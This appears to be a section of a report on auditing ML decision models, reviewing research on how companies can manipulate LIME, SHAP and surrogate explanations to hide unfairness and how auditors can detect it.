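| What someone chooses | Who can choose it | What an auditor should ask for |
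|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | The other models the developer considered, with their explanations |
| Outputs | Developer, or a company that hosts the model | Repeated outputs for the same application, and the real decisions |
| Background data | Whoever holds the applicants' records | A sample that the auditor selects |
| Encoding of features | Developer's data team | The raw data and a record of every conversion |
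| Method and settings | Whoever runs the explanation | Settings fixed before anyone sees a result |
| Explanation to publish | Whoever reports to the auditor | Every explanation produced, and the model's own decisions |

### The model and its outputs

A *Rashomon set* is a group of models that predict about equally well but may rely on different features. *X Hacking* (2024) examines what happens if a developer chooses a model from this set based on its explanation. The experiment compared a baseline random forest with alternatives that software built and tested automatically. Several alternatives reversed the relationship between one feature and its SHAP values. They were also more accurate than the baseline, so a developer could defend choosing one on accuracy alone. The paper cautions that standard tools may not find a suitable model in a reasonable time.

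The risk also depends on the software. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated model-building tools on 28 data sets. AutoGluon produced larger sets of models that performed almost equally well, but their explanations were stable. H2O produced smaller sets whose predictions and explanations differed more, so its users faced a considerably greater risk.

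An explanation obtained this way may describe the chosen model correctly. It misleads when the developer presents it as true of any accurate model, for example to argue that the data themselves justify relying on a feature. The auditor can test that argument only by seeing the models the developer rejected.

Someone who hosts a model for others can also alter its outputs without changing the model. Yuan and Dasgupta (2024), in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, proved that exact Shapley values can't reveal scores swapped between groups, because swapping leaves the average unchanged. LIME and practical versions of SHAP did detect some of the swaps. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, report a subtler version of the attack that left the protected attribute with a SHAP value of effectively zero. The attack clearly improved most fairness scores on a small diabetes data set,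 but not on German Credit.

These swaps make one applicant's score depend on who else is in the same batch. An auditor can look for this by submitting the same application in several different batches, and by comparing the outputs with the decisions applicants received. Yuan and Dasgupta agree that consistency checks would make shuffling easier to detect.

### The background data

A different background gives SHAP a different total to divide among the features. Suppose a model predicts these probabilities of default:

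| | Low savings | High savings |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Woman | 0.7 | 0.1 |

For a woman with low savings, the attributions depend on which man she is compared with:

- a man with low savings: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, made up of 0.4 for sex and 0 for savings
- a man with high savings: 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, made up of 0.2 for sex and 0.4 for savings

Both attributions have changed, although the model and the woman are the same. Filling the background with men who have high savings halves the apparent effect of sex. This works because the model penalizes women only when their savings are low. If it added the same amount to every woman's risk, choosing different men for the background could not change this woman's attribution for sex.

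In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) tested how much a company could influence an audit by choosing which data to supply. In their scenario, the auditor already has the model's outputs for everyone and knows that one group does better. The company claims that acceptable features account for the gap. To check this, the auditor uses SHAP to compare members of the disadvantaged group with a background drawn from the other group. The averaged SHAP values add up to the gap, so a large value for the protected attribute would undermine the company's defence. For privacy reasons, the company supplies a sample from each group instead of its full records. It draws the disadvantaged group's sample honestly but selects the background to make the protected attribute look unimportant.

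The researchers ran 46 such tests with samples of 200 people or communities, using neural networks, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. On COMPAS and a set of Portuguese bank customers, the protected attribute's attribution shrank by a median of about 90%. On census income records and Communities and Crime, the median reduction was about 50% and the largest was 90%. In one census example, gender went from the largest negative attribution to the sixth largest.

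The auditor's statistical checks consistently failed to detect the manipulation. They compared the model's outputs for the sample with its outputs for the whole group, and the company had chosen a sample whose outputs looked typical. Rerunning SHAP on the supplied sample wouldn't have helped either, because it would have produced the same misleading attributions. Laberge and colleagues therefore describe the sample as fake evidence of fairness.

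In its main form, the technique hides only one protected attribute, and it applies to marginal SHAP values but not conditional ones. It also does not change the gap in outcomes.

The best precaution is for the auditor to choose the sample. In this scenario, the auditor already has a list of everyone's outputs, so the auditor could pick 200 entries at random and request those records. The company would disclose no more personal data than before. If the company must choose, the auditor should at least compare the sample's incomes, debts and other features with those of the whole group, because checking outputs alone was not enough.

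### The encoding of features

A feature's *encoding* is the form in which the model or the explanation method receives it. For example, age can be an exact number or a range, and an analyst may merge racial categories because some contain few people. Analysts often make these routine decisions without thinking about explanations.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how the way features are represented affects SHAP explanations, using two sets of US survey data, one on income and one on public health insurance. When they retrained an income model with age grouped into ranges, age moved by as much as 20 places in the SHAP ranking. Among people for whom age had ranked first, it often fell three to five places.

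In a further test, the model stayed fixed and only the encoding of the data that SHAP received changed. For one person in the income data, replacing exact ages with 12 equal ranges moved age from first to fifth in importance. In the health-insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

A small example from the paper suggests why. Four loan applicants are aged 30, 40, 40 and 50, and the 30-year-old's age looks unusually low. If the lender records ages only as "under 50" or "50 and above", three of the four applicants fall in the same range. When SHAP replaces the youngest applicant's age with a background value, that value is usually the same range. The model's output then doesn't change, so age gets less credit.

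A dishonest supplier can choose the ranges to hide a feature's importance. In the fixed-model tests, the ranges that Hwang and colleagues selected to hide age usually placed it lower in the ranking than equal ranges did. To check that the explanations still described the model, they counted how often the attributions added up to its original decision. The attributions did so at least 98% of the time for race. For age, the figure ranged from 89% with two ranges in the income data to 97% with seven in the health-insurance data.

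If 89% of explanations match the model's decision, about one in nine supports a decision that the model didn't make. An auditor who adds up the attributions for a few dozen people would probably find some of these mismatches, but the same check would find very few with race.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) is more reassuring about ordinary encoding choices. Patel trained a random forest on census income data, froze it and explained its predictions for 120 people, with age grouped in six ways. SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its run-to-run variation under all six groupings, and LIME's did under two. The median changes in SHAP ranged from 2.4 to 59 times that variation. But the three most important features typically stayed the same.

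The two studies counted features differently, which may explain part of the contrast. The income data in the 2025 study had eight features, so a move of 20 places is possible only if the ranking lists each category, such as each occupation, separately. Patel ranked each feature as a single item, so the ranking had only 12 places. An auditor who reads only the top few features might therefore miss nothing when someone changes the encoding with no intent to manipulate the explanation, but one who relies on the size of an attribution could be misled.

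Patel also shows that ordinary checks of the model would not reveal the change. Depending on the grouping, between 0.8% and 5.8% of the predicted classes changed, and the model's overall accuracy score barely moved. Yet for 45% to 94% of people, the predicted class stayed the same while SHAP's attribution for age changed by clearly more than random variation. LIME's median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545, so checking local fidelity would not reveal the change either.

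LIME's smaller response doesn't make it safer than SHAP. Its attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between runs, which makes a real change harder to see. SHAP also has to divide any change in the model's output among the features, whereas LIME can include it in its constant term. Patel could not tell how much of the difference in response this explains.

Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data engineering as well as the model. To do this, the auditor needs the raw records, the code that converts them, and a reason for each grouping. If an explanation uses ranges, the auditor should ask for a second one that uses exact values. The supplier should have to explain any large difference between the two, although a difference does not prove bad intent.

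### The method and its settings

A supplier can produce many explanations of one decision by varying LIME's kernel width, number of bins and random seed. A lender that tries five kernel widths, four numbers of bins and 20 seeds has 400 LIME explanations of the same refusal, and using SHAP as well would give it more. It can submit whichever it likes, and none of the settings would look unusual.

A supplier can also choose settings that make an explanation look more trustworthy. In Patel's tests, turning on LIME's quartile bins raised the median R² from 0.545 to 0.623. The surrogate fitted better partly because accounting for the range a value falls into is easier than accounting for the value itself. Someone who saw only the two R² figures would prefer the binned explanation, although it can't distinguish between two people in the same range.

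The auditor should therefore fix the method and all its settings before the supplier has seen any results, or run the explanation independently. Patel recommends always reporting how much an explanation changes when only the seed changes. Without that figure, neither side can tell whether a difference between explanations produced with different settings is due to the settings or to chance.

### Which explanation to publish

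A supplier who may publish any simple model that imitates the black box can look for one that seems fair. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied this using short lists of if-then rules as *global* surrogates, which imitate the black box for a whole group of people. They measured fidelity as the share of people who get the same decision from the surrogate as from the black box, and unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

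High fidelity does little to stop a surrogate from understating a model's unfairness. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so its unfairness, measured as the difference in approval rates, is 0.20. A surrogate copies all these decisions except that it approves ten of the women the bank refused. It agrees with the bank on 190 of 200 people, a fidelity of 95%, but its unfairness is only 0.10 because all ten errors favour women.

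The researchers generated many rule lists and looked for ones that were at most half as unfair as the black box. From those they chose the one with the highest fidelity:

| Data set | Black box's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| COMPAS | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The census result is more worrying than the COMPAS result, because the COMPAS surrogate disagreed with the black box about one defendant in four, and an auditor who asked for its fidelity might well reject it. Both surrogates also hid the use of protected attributes. A separate feature-ranking tool placed gender second in the census black box and last in its surrogate. On COMPAS, it placed race fifth in the black box and thirteenth in the surrogate.

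Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, obtained higher fidelity with a different kind of surrogate, logistic regression. They used four data sets and four measures of unfairness. Surrogates with less than half the black box's unfairness had fidelity above 92% on census income, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on a set of Taiwanese credit-card customers. The COMPAS result is stronger evidence than the credit-card result. The credit-card black boxes had an unfairness of only about 0.03 in rates of favourable decisions, so a surrogate could halve it by changing fewer than 2% of the decisions, whereas the COMPAS black boxes started at 0.24 or more.

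Aïvodji and colleagues found that such a surrogate usually matched the model about as well on new people as on those it had been fitted to, so an auditor who tests it on new people may not expose it. A surrogate could also closely match models other than the one it was built to explain. One surrogate built on census data had 95% fidelity to a neural network and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other kinds of model. A lender could therefore keep publishing the same flattering explanation after replacing its model, and an auditor checking fidelity would often find nothing wrong.

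They suggest instead calculating the range of unfairness among surrogates with a given level of fidelity. If even the fairest of these is about as unfair as the black box, the supplier can't choose one that makes the black box look fairer. If the range is wide, the published surrogate is little evidence of how fair the black box is. The range was wider for census income than for COMPAS, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier on the census data.

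Most of this evidence doesn't apply directly to LIME and SHAP, because both fit their surrogate by a fixed procedure. A supplier can't pick the surrogate freely and has to influence the result through the settings or the data. The 2019 study did include a local version, for answering individual complaints. For every woman in the census data whose refusal it examined, the study found a rule list that gave her the same decision as the black box and treated men and women with similar records equally. This is a weak test, because the rule list had to match the black box for only one person, so even a rule that refused everybody would have passed.

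*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* nevertheless regards fairwashing as a structural risk of all post hoc explanations. The counting example supports a narrower version of that claim. A surrogate that doesn't match the black box everywhere makes some errors, and a supplier who can pick the surrogate can pick who benefits from those errors. An auditor should therefore always measure unfairness on the black box's decisions, not the surrogate's. In the bank example, that means reporting a gap of 0.20, even if the surrogate with a gap of 0.10 is very faithful.

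## What protects an audit from a manipulated explanation?

The best protection is to test the model's decisions about real people, because a scaffolded classifier must apply its biased rule to them for the deployer to benefit. Researchers have also tried to repair the explanations by making perturbed inputs more realistic, looking for signs of a second rule, or combining LIME with SHAP. These repairs worked against the classifiers they tested, but those classifiers were not designed to evade them.

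### Perturbed inputs that look real

A scaffolded classifier cannot distinguish a perturbed application from a real one if the perturbed application looks like something a real person might submit. If it applies the biased rule to that application, the bias appears in the attributions, and if it applies the innocent rule instead, it will also treat similar real applicants fairly.

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed a version of SHAP built on this principle. Ordinary SHAP fills in absent features from any applicant in the background data. Their Neighbourhood SHAP gives each background applicant a weight:

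weight = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between that applicant and the person whose decision is being explained, measured on the absent features, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose the person is 19 and has held her job for a year. Ordinary SHAP may combine her age with a 50-year-old's 25 years of service. Neighbourhood SHAP gives that 50-year-old almost no weight, so most of the values come from people whose job histories would be plausible for her.

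Ghalebikesabi and colleagues report that narrower neighbourhoods placed more of the model's evaluations among realistic inputs and made the attributions more robust to scaffolded classifiers. They recommend plotting the attributions over a range of widths, which needs no new queries because only the weights change.

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja made both LIME and SHAP harder to deceive by training a data generator on real records and using it to produce the perturbed inputs, an approach often called focused sampling. A third option is a version of LIME that uses rules about which combinations of values can occur. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, it also weakens the deception, but experts have to write the rules by hand and the data must be discrete.

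Conditional SHAP values also avoid unrealistic inputs, but they can credit a feature that the model never uses, as in the example of a feature and its exact copy. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues reweighted marginal values partly to avoid this problem.

### What realism costs

Neighbourhood SHAP makes a narrower comparison than ordinary SHAP. Its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a person and its average output for similar people, so their sizes cannot be compared directly with those of ordinary SHAP values. Carmichael and Scheirer accept that the method resists scaffolding but say it is unclear how good its explanations are compared with those of ordinary SHAP.

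A neighbourhood can also be too narrow to show discrimination. Suppose a classifier refuses every woman, and the background data contain equal numbers of men and women who are otherwise identical to one refused woman. If the distance between her and each man is 1, her attribution for sex depends on the width:

| Width, σ | Weight of each man | Attribution for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 0.50 |
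| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At a width of 0.5, the method compares her almost entirely with other women, whom the classifier also rejects, so the attribution to sex is close to zero even though sex alone decided the outcome. Leaving sex out of the distance measure would bring the attribution back to 0.50.

The attributions also vary more with the choice of background data when few people resemble the applicant. As one safeguard, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest choosing a width at which the nearest quarter of the background applicants have no more than three quarters of the total weight.

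No choice of width solves the problem of correlated features. If everyone with long service is over 40, no realistic input combines long service with youth, so an auditor who tests only realistic inputs can't tell which of the two features the model uses. Unrealistic inputs can separate them, but a dishonest deployer can control the model's outputs on those inputs.

### Scoring explanations on real records

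An auditor can also keep the usual explanations and test them against the model's real decisions. Rawal and colleagues' score, AXE, starts with the features that an explanation ranks highest for a person and finds the real people with the most similar values for those features. It then predicts the model's decision for that person from the model's decisions for these neighbours. A good explanation names features that make these predictions accurate.

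The method never alters a record, so a scaffolded classifier has no artificial inputs to detect. Across the ten scaffolded classifiers, explanations that named the protected attribute scored between 0.955 and 1, and those that named a decoy scored between 0.680 and 0.765.

These classifiers were an easy test because the protected attribute alone determined nearly every real decision. The difference would be smaller if sex were one of several influences. A high score also only shows that a feature predicts the decisions. If the model relies on years of service and women tend to have fewer, sex could get a high score even if the model never uses it.

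### Catching a classifier that contradicts itself

A scaffolded classifier often gives a perturbed input a different decision from the real people closest to it. Carmichael and Scheirer built a detector around this inconsistency. The auditor collects real records and obtains the model's decision for each one. For any further input, the detector finds the nearest real records and calculates:

score = distance to opposite decisions / (distance to opposite decisions + distance to same decisions)

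Suppose a bank refuses a woman but approves a perturbed copy of her application. The nearest refused applicants are at a distance of 1 from the copy, and the nearest approved applicants are at a distance of 3. The copy's score is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If the bank had refused the copy too, the score would have been 3/(1 + 3), or 0.75.

A single low score is weak evidence of manipulation, because any model has to switch from approval to refusal somewhere. The detector therefore compares the scores of many perturbed inputs with those of real records that the auditor held back. The more the perturbed inputs' scores fall below those of the real records, the higher the detection value.

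| Explanation method | Detection value without scaffolding | Detection value with scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

With a suitable threshold, the detector caught every scaffolded classifier on all three data sets and raised no false alarms. Any threshold from 0 to 0.12 would have worked for SHAP, but LIME needed one between 0.11 and 0.12, because its copies are so unrealistic that even an ordinary classifier's answers to them look odd. Carmichael and Scheirer found these ranges after seeing the results, whereas an auditor would have to choose a threshold beforehand. With LIME, a small error could mean missing a deception or accusing an honest firm.

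The same score can help to recover a truthful explanation. The auditor discards perturbed inputs with abnormally low scores and generates replacements until there are enough to fit the surrogate. Carmichael and Scheirer measured the result by the rank correlation between the explanation and the features that the classifier really used:

| Data set and number of decoys | LIME: no scaffolding | LIME: scaffolded | LIME: repaired | SHAP: no scaffolding | SHAP: scaffolded | SHAP: repaired |
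|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| COMPAS, two | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| German Credit, one | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime, one | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Communities and Crime, two | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

Even a correct explanation scores well below 1 here, because these classifiers use a single feature but the measure also depends on how the explanation orders the unused ones. With ten features and no ties, an explanation that puts the right feature first scores only 0.52. The COMPAS figures are the easiest to interpret because the repair brought LIME back to about its original level. On Communities and Crime, some repaired explanations scored higher than those of the classifier without scaffolding, so the measure may be too crude to judge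 the repair there.

The detector needs few queries. On COMPAS, its results became steady after about 1,000 perturbed inputs, and it worked almost as well with a tenth of the real records. But the auditor must have suitable real records, which can be expensive or hard to collect. Carmichael and Scheirer also advise limiting the rate of queries so that the firm doesn't notice the audit. They did not test a classifier that uses its innocent rule only some of the time, and they cite other research showing that occasional manipulation is hard to detect.

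### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

As a scaffolded classifier gets better at recognising perturbed inputs, LIME fails late, while SHAP fails gradually. Chauhan and colleagues tried to combine both properties in SHLIME, which multiplies each feature's LIME attribution by its SHAP value.

On COMPAS, the combination, SHLIME, did so. The accuracy of its explanations stayed above 0.8 until the classifier's F1 score for recognising perturbed inputs reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually. But each classifier in the test was designed to fool either LIME or SHAP alone. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build one to fool the combination, so the comparison with the separate methods isn't fair. They also did not check how well SHLIME explains honest models.

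Multiplying LIME's and SHAP's attributions also has weaknesses. When scaffolding reduces LIME's attribution for race to 0.0, as it did for one COMPAS defendant, the product is 0 whatever SHAP's attribution is. The product's sign can also mislead. Attributions of −0.4 and −0.3 both mean that a feature lowers the output, but their product is +0.12. The products also no longer sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline, so the explanation loses SHAP's local accuracy.

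An auditor who has run both LIME and SHAP learns more by looking at the results separately. A feature that LIME ignores and SHAP ranks first deserves further investigation, although the methods also often disagree about models that were not built to manipulate their explanations.

### Testing decisions on real cases

An auditor can avoid perturbed inputs by comparing the decisions that groups of real applicants receive. If a classifier refuses every woman and approves every man, ten applicants of each sex would be enough to reveal the disparity. If ten approvals and ten refusals were assigned to these twenty applicants at random, this pattern would appear about once in 185,000 trials.

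An auditor needs more records to detect a smaller difference. If a bank approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the auditor needs about 750 records for each group to measure the gap to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

Querying a model more may help an auditor more than inspecting its internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and simulated auditors who had to estimate the gap between two groups' average outputs. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor had a moderately large model to analyse the answers. Access to the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between average outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs already has the right kind of information. The classifiers used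 only five features and artificial data, so the exact reductions in error may differ for a lender's model.

An auditor can also use real decisions to test a reason that a bank offers for a gap in approval rates. Suppose the bank says it approves fewer women because they more often apply for loans with high instalments. The auditor can compare men and women whose instalments are similar. If the bank approves 90% of men with low instalments but only 75% of women with low instalments, something other than instalments must account for that difference, perhaps sex or another feature such as income. The auditor can match applicants on further features, but each one leaves fewer people to compare.

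### Decisions that change after the audit

An outcome test protects people only if the model that passes it is also the one that makes later decisions. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, studied a company that passes an audit and then deploys a different model. The new model must give the same answers for the records that the auditor checked, but it can change any of the others. They proved that the company can always increase the gap between the groups by at least:

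(N − B) / s

B is the number of records the auditor checks, and s is the size of the larger group. N is the number of decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, which are refusals in the favoured group and approvals in the other.

Suppose the audited model approves 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The gap in approval rates is 0.10, and N is 900, the 400 rejected men plus the 500 approved women. After an audit of 300 records, the company can still increase the gap by (900 − 300)/1,000, or 0.60. To limit the increase to 0.10, the auditor would have to check 800 of the 2,000 records and choose exactly the ones the company would most like to change.

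This calculation assumes that the company can alter each decision independently. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to logistic regression or a neural network, it could do less damage than the formula allows. More checks reduced the damage further but didn't eliminate it.

The bank also needs to know which records the auditor checked before it changes the others. An auditor can prevent this by drawing a random sample from decisions already sent to applicants, since the bank can't change those. The bank could still falsify its log, so the auditor should confirm some entries with the applicants. Verma and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the auditor's expectations about the model can also limit manipulation under some conditions, if the auditor keeps them private.

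A company that supplies the audit data can also cheat without changing its model. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines ways to alter an audit data set so that it appears to comply with fairness measures such as disparate impact, and statistical tests that might catch such changes. It is safer for the auditor to choose the records, as with SHAP's background data.

### What access to the model adds

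Seeing only a model's decisions is not enough to detect some kinds of deception. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained another 1,500 small classifiers and measured how well a detector could separate false answers from honest ones. The measure, *AUROC*, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

When the detector was given only approvals and refusals, its score stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each decision raised the detector's score by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06, and adding the one nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the earliest layer retains details of the input that later layers have lost. When the detector had access to more than the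 decisions, additional queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

This result is compatible with that of Carmichael and Scheirer, who caught scaffolded classifiers from decisions alone. Their auditor had many real records with decisions from the same model and could look for contradictions among them. Goyal and colleagues' detector had to classify each answer separately, for a model it had not encountered before. The deceptions also differ. A scaffolded classifier computes its answer from the input it receives, so its internal layers would be genuine. An auditor would need to study the code or the weights themselves to find its second rule.

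### Explanations from a remote service

Most applicants see neither the model nor its code, only the explanation the company sends them. In *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare a company that hides its real reason to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their race and blames their shoes. They show that a remote service can always do this for a single refusal, by constructing a harmless rule that leads to the same decision and explaining that rule instead of the real one.

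If a remote service gives a false reason for rejecting one applicant, it may accept another to whom the same reason applies, and that contradiction would expose the lie. But Le Merrer and Trédan found that someone who collects several explanations has a low chance of finding such a contradiction in practice. An auditor who can compare thousands of decisions has a better chance than an applicant with only one decision letter.

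*ExpProof* (2025) deals with part of this problem through a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the secret information behind it. It works as follows for LIME:

1. The company publishes the explanation settings and a *commitment* to the model's weights. The commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it hides the weights but prevents the company from replacing them later.
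2. It also commits to the random numbers that will determine LIME's perturbed inputs.
3. For each application, it calculates the decision and the LIME explanation.
4. It sends both with a proof that they came from the committed weights and that the explanation is a valid LIME solution, within a stated tolerance.

This stops the lender from explaining a different model. It also prevents the lender from running LIME with 20 seeds and choosing the most convenient explanation, if it commits to the random numbers before it knows which applications it must explain. Applicants should still check that the decision in the proof matches the one they received.

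The proof doesn't make LIME a sound method. A company could commit to a scaffolded classifier, get an innocent-looking explanation from LIME, and truthfully prove that LIME had produced it. The kernel width and other settings are public, but the auditor still has to decide whether they are reasonable.

### Telling dishonest errors from honest ones

When a company may choose its own surrogate, even an honest one tends to make the model look fairer than it is. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, showed this for global surrogates. If the surrogate makes errors at the same rates for both groups, it understates the gap between them by:

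gap × (1 + F − T)

A surrogate can understate a gap between groups even when nobody is trying to hide it. Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. In both groups, the surrogate approves 90% of the people the model approves and 10% of those it refuses. It therefore approves 54 + 4 = 58 men and 36 + 6 = 42 women, a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 20. When the surrogate's error rates are the same for both groups, it shows the full gap only if it copies every decision.

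A smaller gap in the surrogate therefore isn't evidence of dishonesty. Shamsabadi and colleagues instead check whether the surrogate's errors differ between the groups. In the earlier example, where the surrogate approved ten women whom the bank had refused, F was 10/60 for women and 0 for men. Their test, FRAUD-Detect, combines such differences into one number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. It needs only the records of people who complained, the decisions they received, and the surrogate's outputs for them.

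In a test on one COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, a company that knew about the method could produce a surrogate with no gap while staying under a detection threshold of 0.2. With the threshold lowered to 0.1, the fairest surrogate that escaped detection had a gap of 0.107, so the company could still hide half the unfairness. An even lower threshold would risk accusing companies whose surrogates make uneven errors by accident. The method also doesn't apply directly to LIME or SHAP.

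*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* goes further, arguing that no post hoc method can certify that a model judges every group by the same criteria. According to the paper, certification depends on knowing what would happen if a person's protected attribute were different, which data can't show without assumptions about cause and effect. If an auditor changes the entry for sex and queries the model again, the result doesn't show how a woman's income or years in the job might have differed had she been a man, so the auditor still has to decide which of those differences the lender may lawfully use.

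### What explanations give away

Companies have reason to limit what auditors and customers see, because explanations can help outsiders copy a model or learn about the people in its training data. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of such attacks and concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works.

The risk that an outsider can copy a model depends on which part of the explanation they use. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, tested this on six tabular data sets and five types of model. LIME's and SHAP's feature rankings gave no systematic advantage, but the boundaries of LIME's bins, such as "income between $28,000 and $41,000", raised the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points.

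LIME's bin boundaries are quartiles of the background data and contain no information about the model, so outsiders can estimate similar ones from their own data. Magara and colleagues did this and also improved how queries are chosen. Their copies of models with continuous features were 7 percentage points more accurate than those from an earlier attack that used LIME's bins. A lender that withholds explanations but still publishes probabilities may therefore gain little protection. The researchers assumed that the outsider had similar data and knew the type of model, and they tested only the default settings of LIME and SHAP.

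The risk to people in the training data may be greater. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, used LIME explanations to infer whether a record was in a model's training data. Models often place training records further from the boundary between two decisions, and LIME's surrogate estimates that distance. The attack needed as few as 30 records whose status was already known, then one query for each new person. Its highest success rate across the explanation methods tested was 0.95. Earlier researchers had found no useful signal of this kind in LIME, so the risk probably varies considerably between models. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, correctly inferring that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

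An explanation can also reveal the data in the application it describes. Oksuz and colleagues report that exact SHAP values from a linear regression let someone reconstruct a person's data exactly. In the earlier example, each extra $1,000 of income lowered the predicted probability of default by 0.01, and the average income was $45,000. Anyone who knows both figures and sees a SHAP value of +0.10 for income can work out that the applicant earns $35,000.

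These findings are a stronger reason for caution about public explanation services than for denying an auditor access to explanations. A regulator can bind an auditor to confidentiality, and an auditor who holds the original applications learns little more about the applicants from their SHAP values. The auditor must store the explanations as securely as the applications. ExpProof can keep a model's weights secret during an audit, but it still releases the explanation and any information that can be inferred from it.

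## Do these explanations help people judge a model?

An accurate explanation can help people notice an obvious fault in a model. In controlled studies, explanations help much less when people use them to make decisions. A misleading explanation can lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject.

### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf and no husky had snow behind it, so the classifier labelled almost any animal in front of snow a wolf. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it worked, then answered again after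 seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a few students might have thought of the snow on a second look anyway. But the change was large, and the students who mentioned snow at first also suggested other patterns.

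Another experiment used the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many such words by hand, then tested both on 1,638 web pages about Christianity or atheism.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

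Anyone who went by the newsgroup score would choose the worse classifier. The researchers asked crowd workers, who knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts, which of the two would do better in the real world. The workers saw explanations of both classifiers side by side, with at most six messages and six words per explanation. The researchers tested LIME and a simpler explanation method, each with two ways of choosing the messages, on 100 people per combination. Workers in every group were good at picking the cleaned classifier, and they did best when they saw LIME explanations of a deliberately varied set of messages. Because every group saw explanations, the experiment doesn't show how well people would have chosen from the messages and predictions alone.

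Crowd workers also helped repair the original classifier by marking words in its explanations that seemed irrelevant to religion. The researchers then retrained it without those words. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, its accuracy on the web pages had clearly improved, although the workers didn't know those pages existed.

In all these tests, the fault was obvious once someone saw it, and nobody was trying to hide it. Most people would see that a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow is faulty. A fault in a loan model may be harder to recognise, because years in the current job is a plausible reason to refuse a loan even when it acts as a proxy for sex.

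### Data scientists and SHAP's charts

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 people who worked with machine learning at a large technology company examine a model that predicted incomes. Five used SHAP's charts, and six used a *generalized additive model*, a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. The researchers had put six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the people in the data who earned more than $50,000, which made the predictions jump at that age.

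On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a success. Ten of the 11 doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, but the researchers had asked them directly about that. Four of the problems were faults in the features themselves, and participants found only one of these on average. One participant wasn't sure why age 38 had such a strong influence, but said that the explanation clearly showed it and that it made sense. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

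All 11 had one of the two tools, so this part of the study doesn't show whether they would have found more or fewer problems without it.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to the content. But they were no more likely to voice a suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated it favourably.

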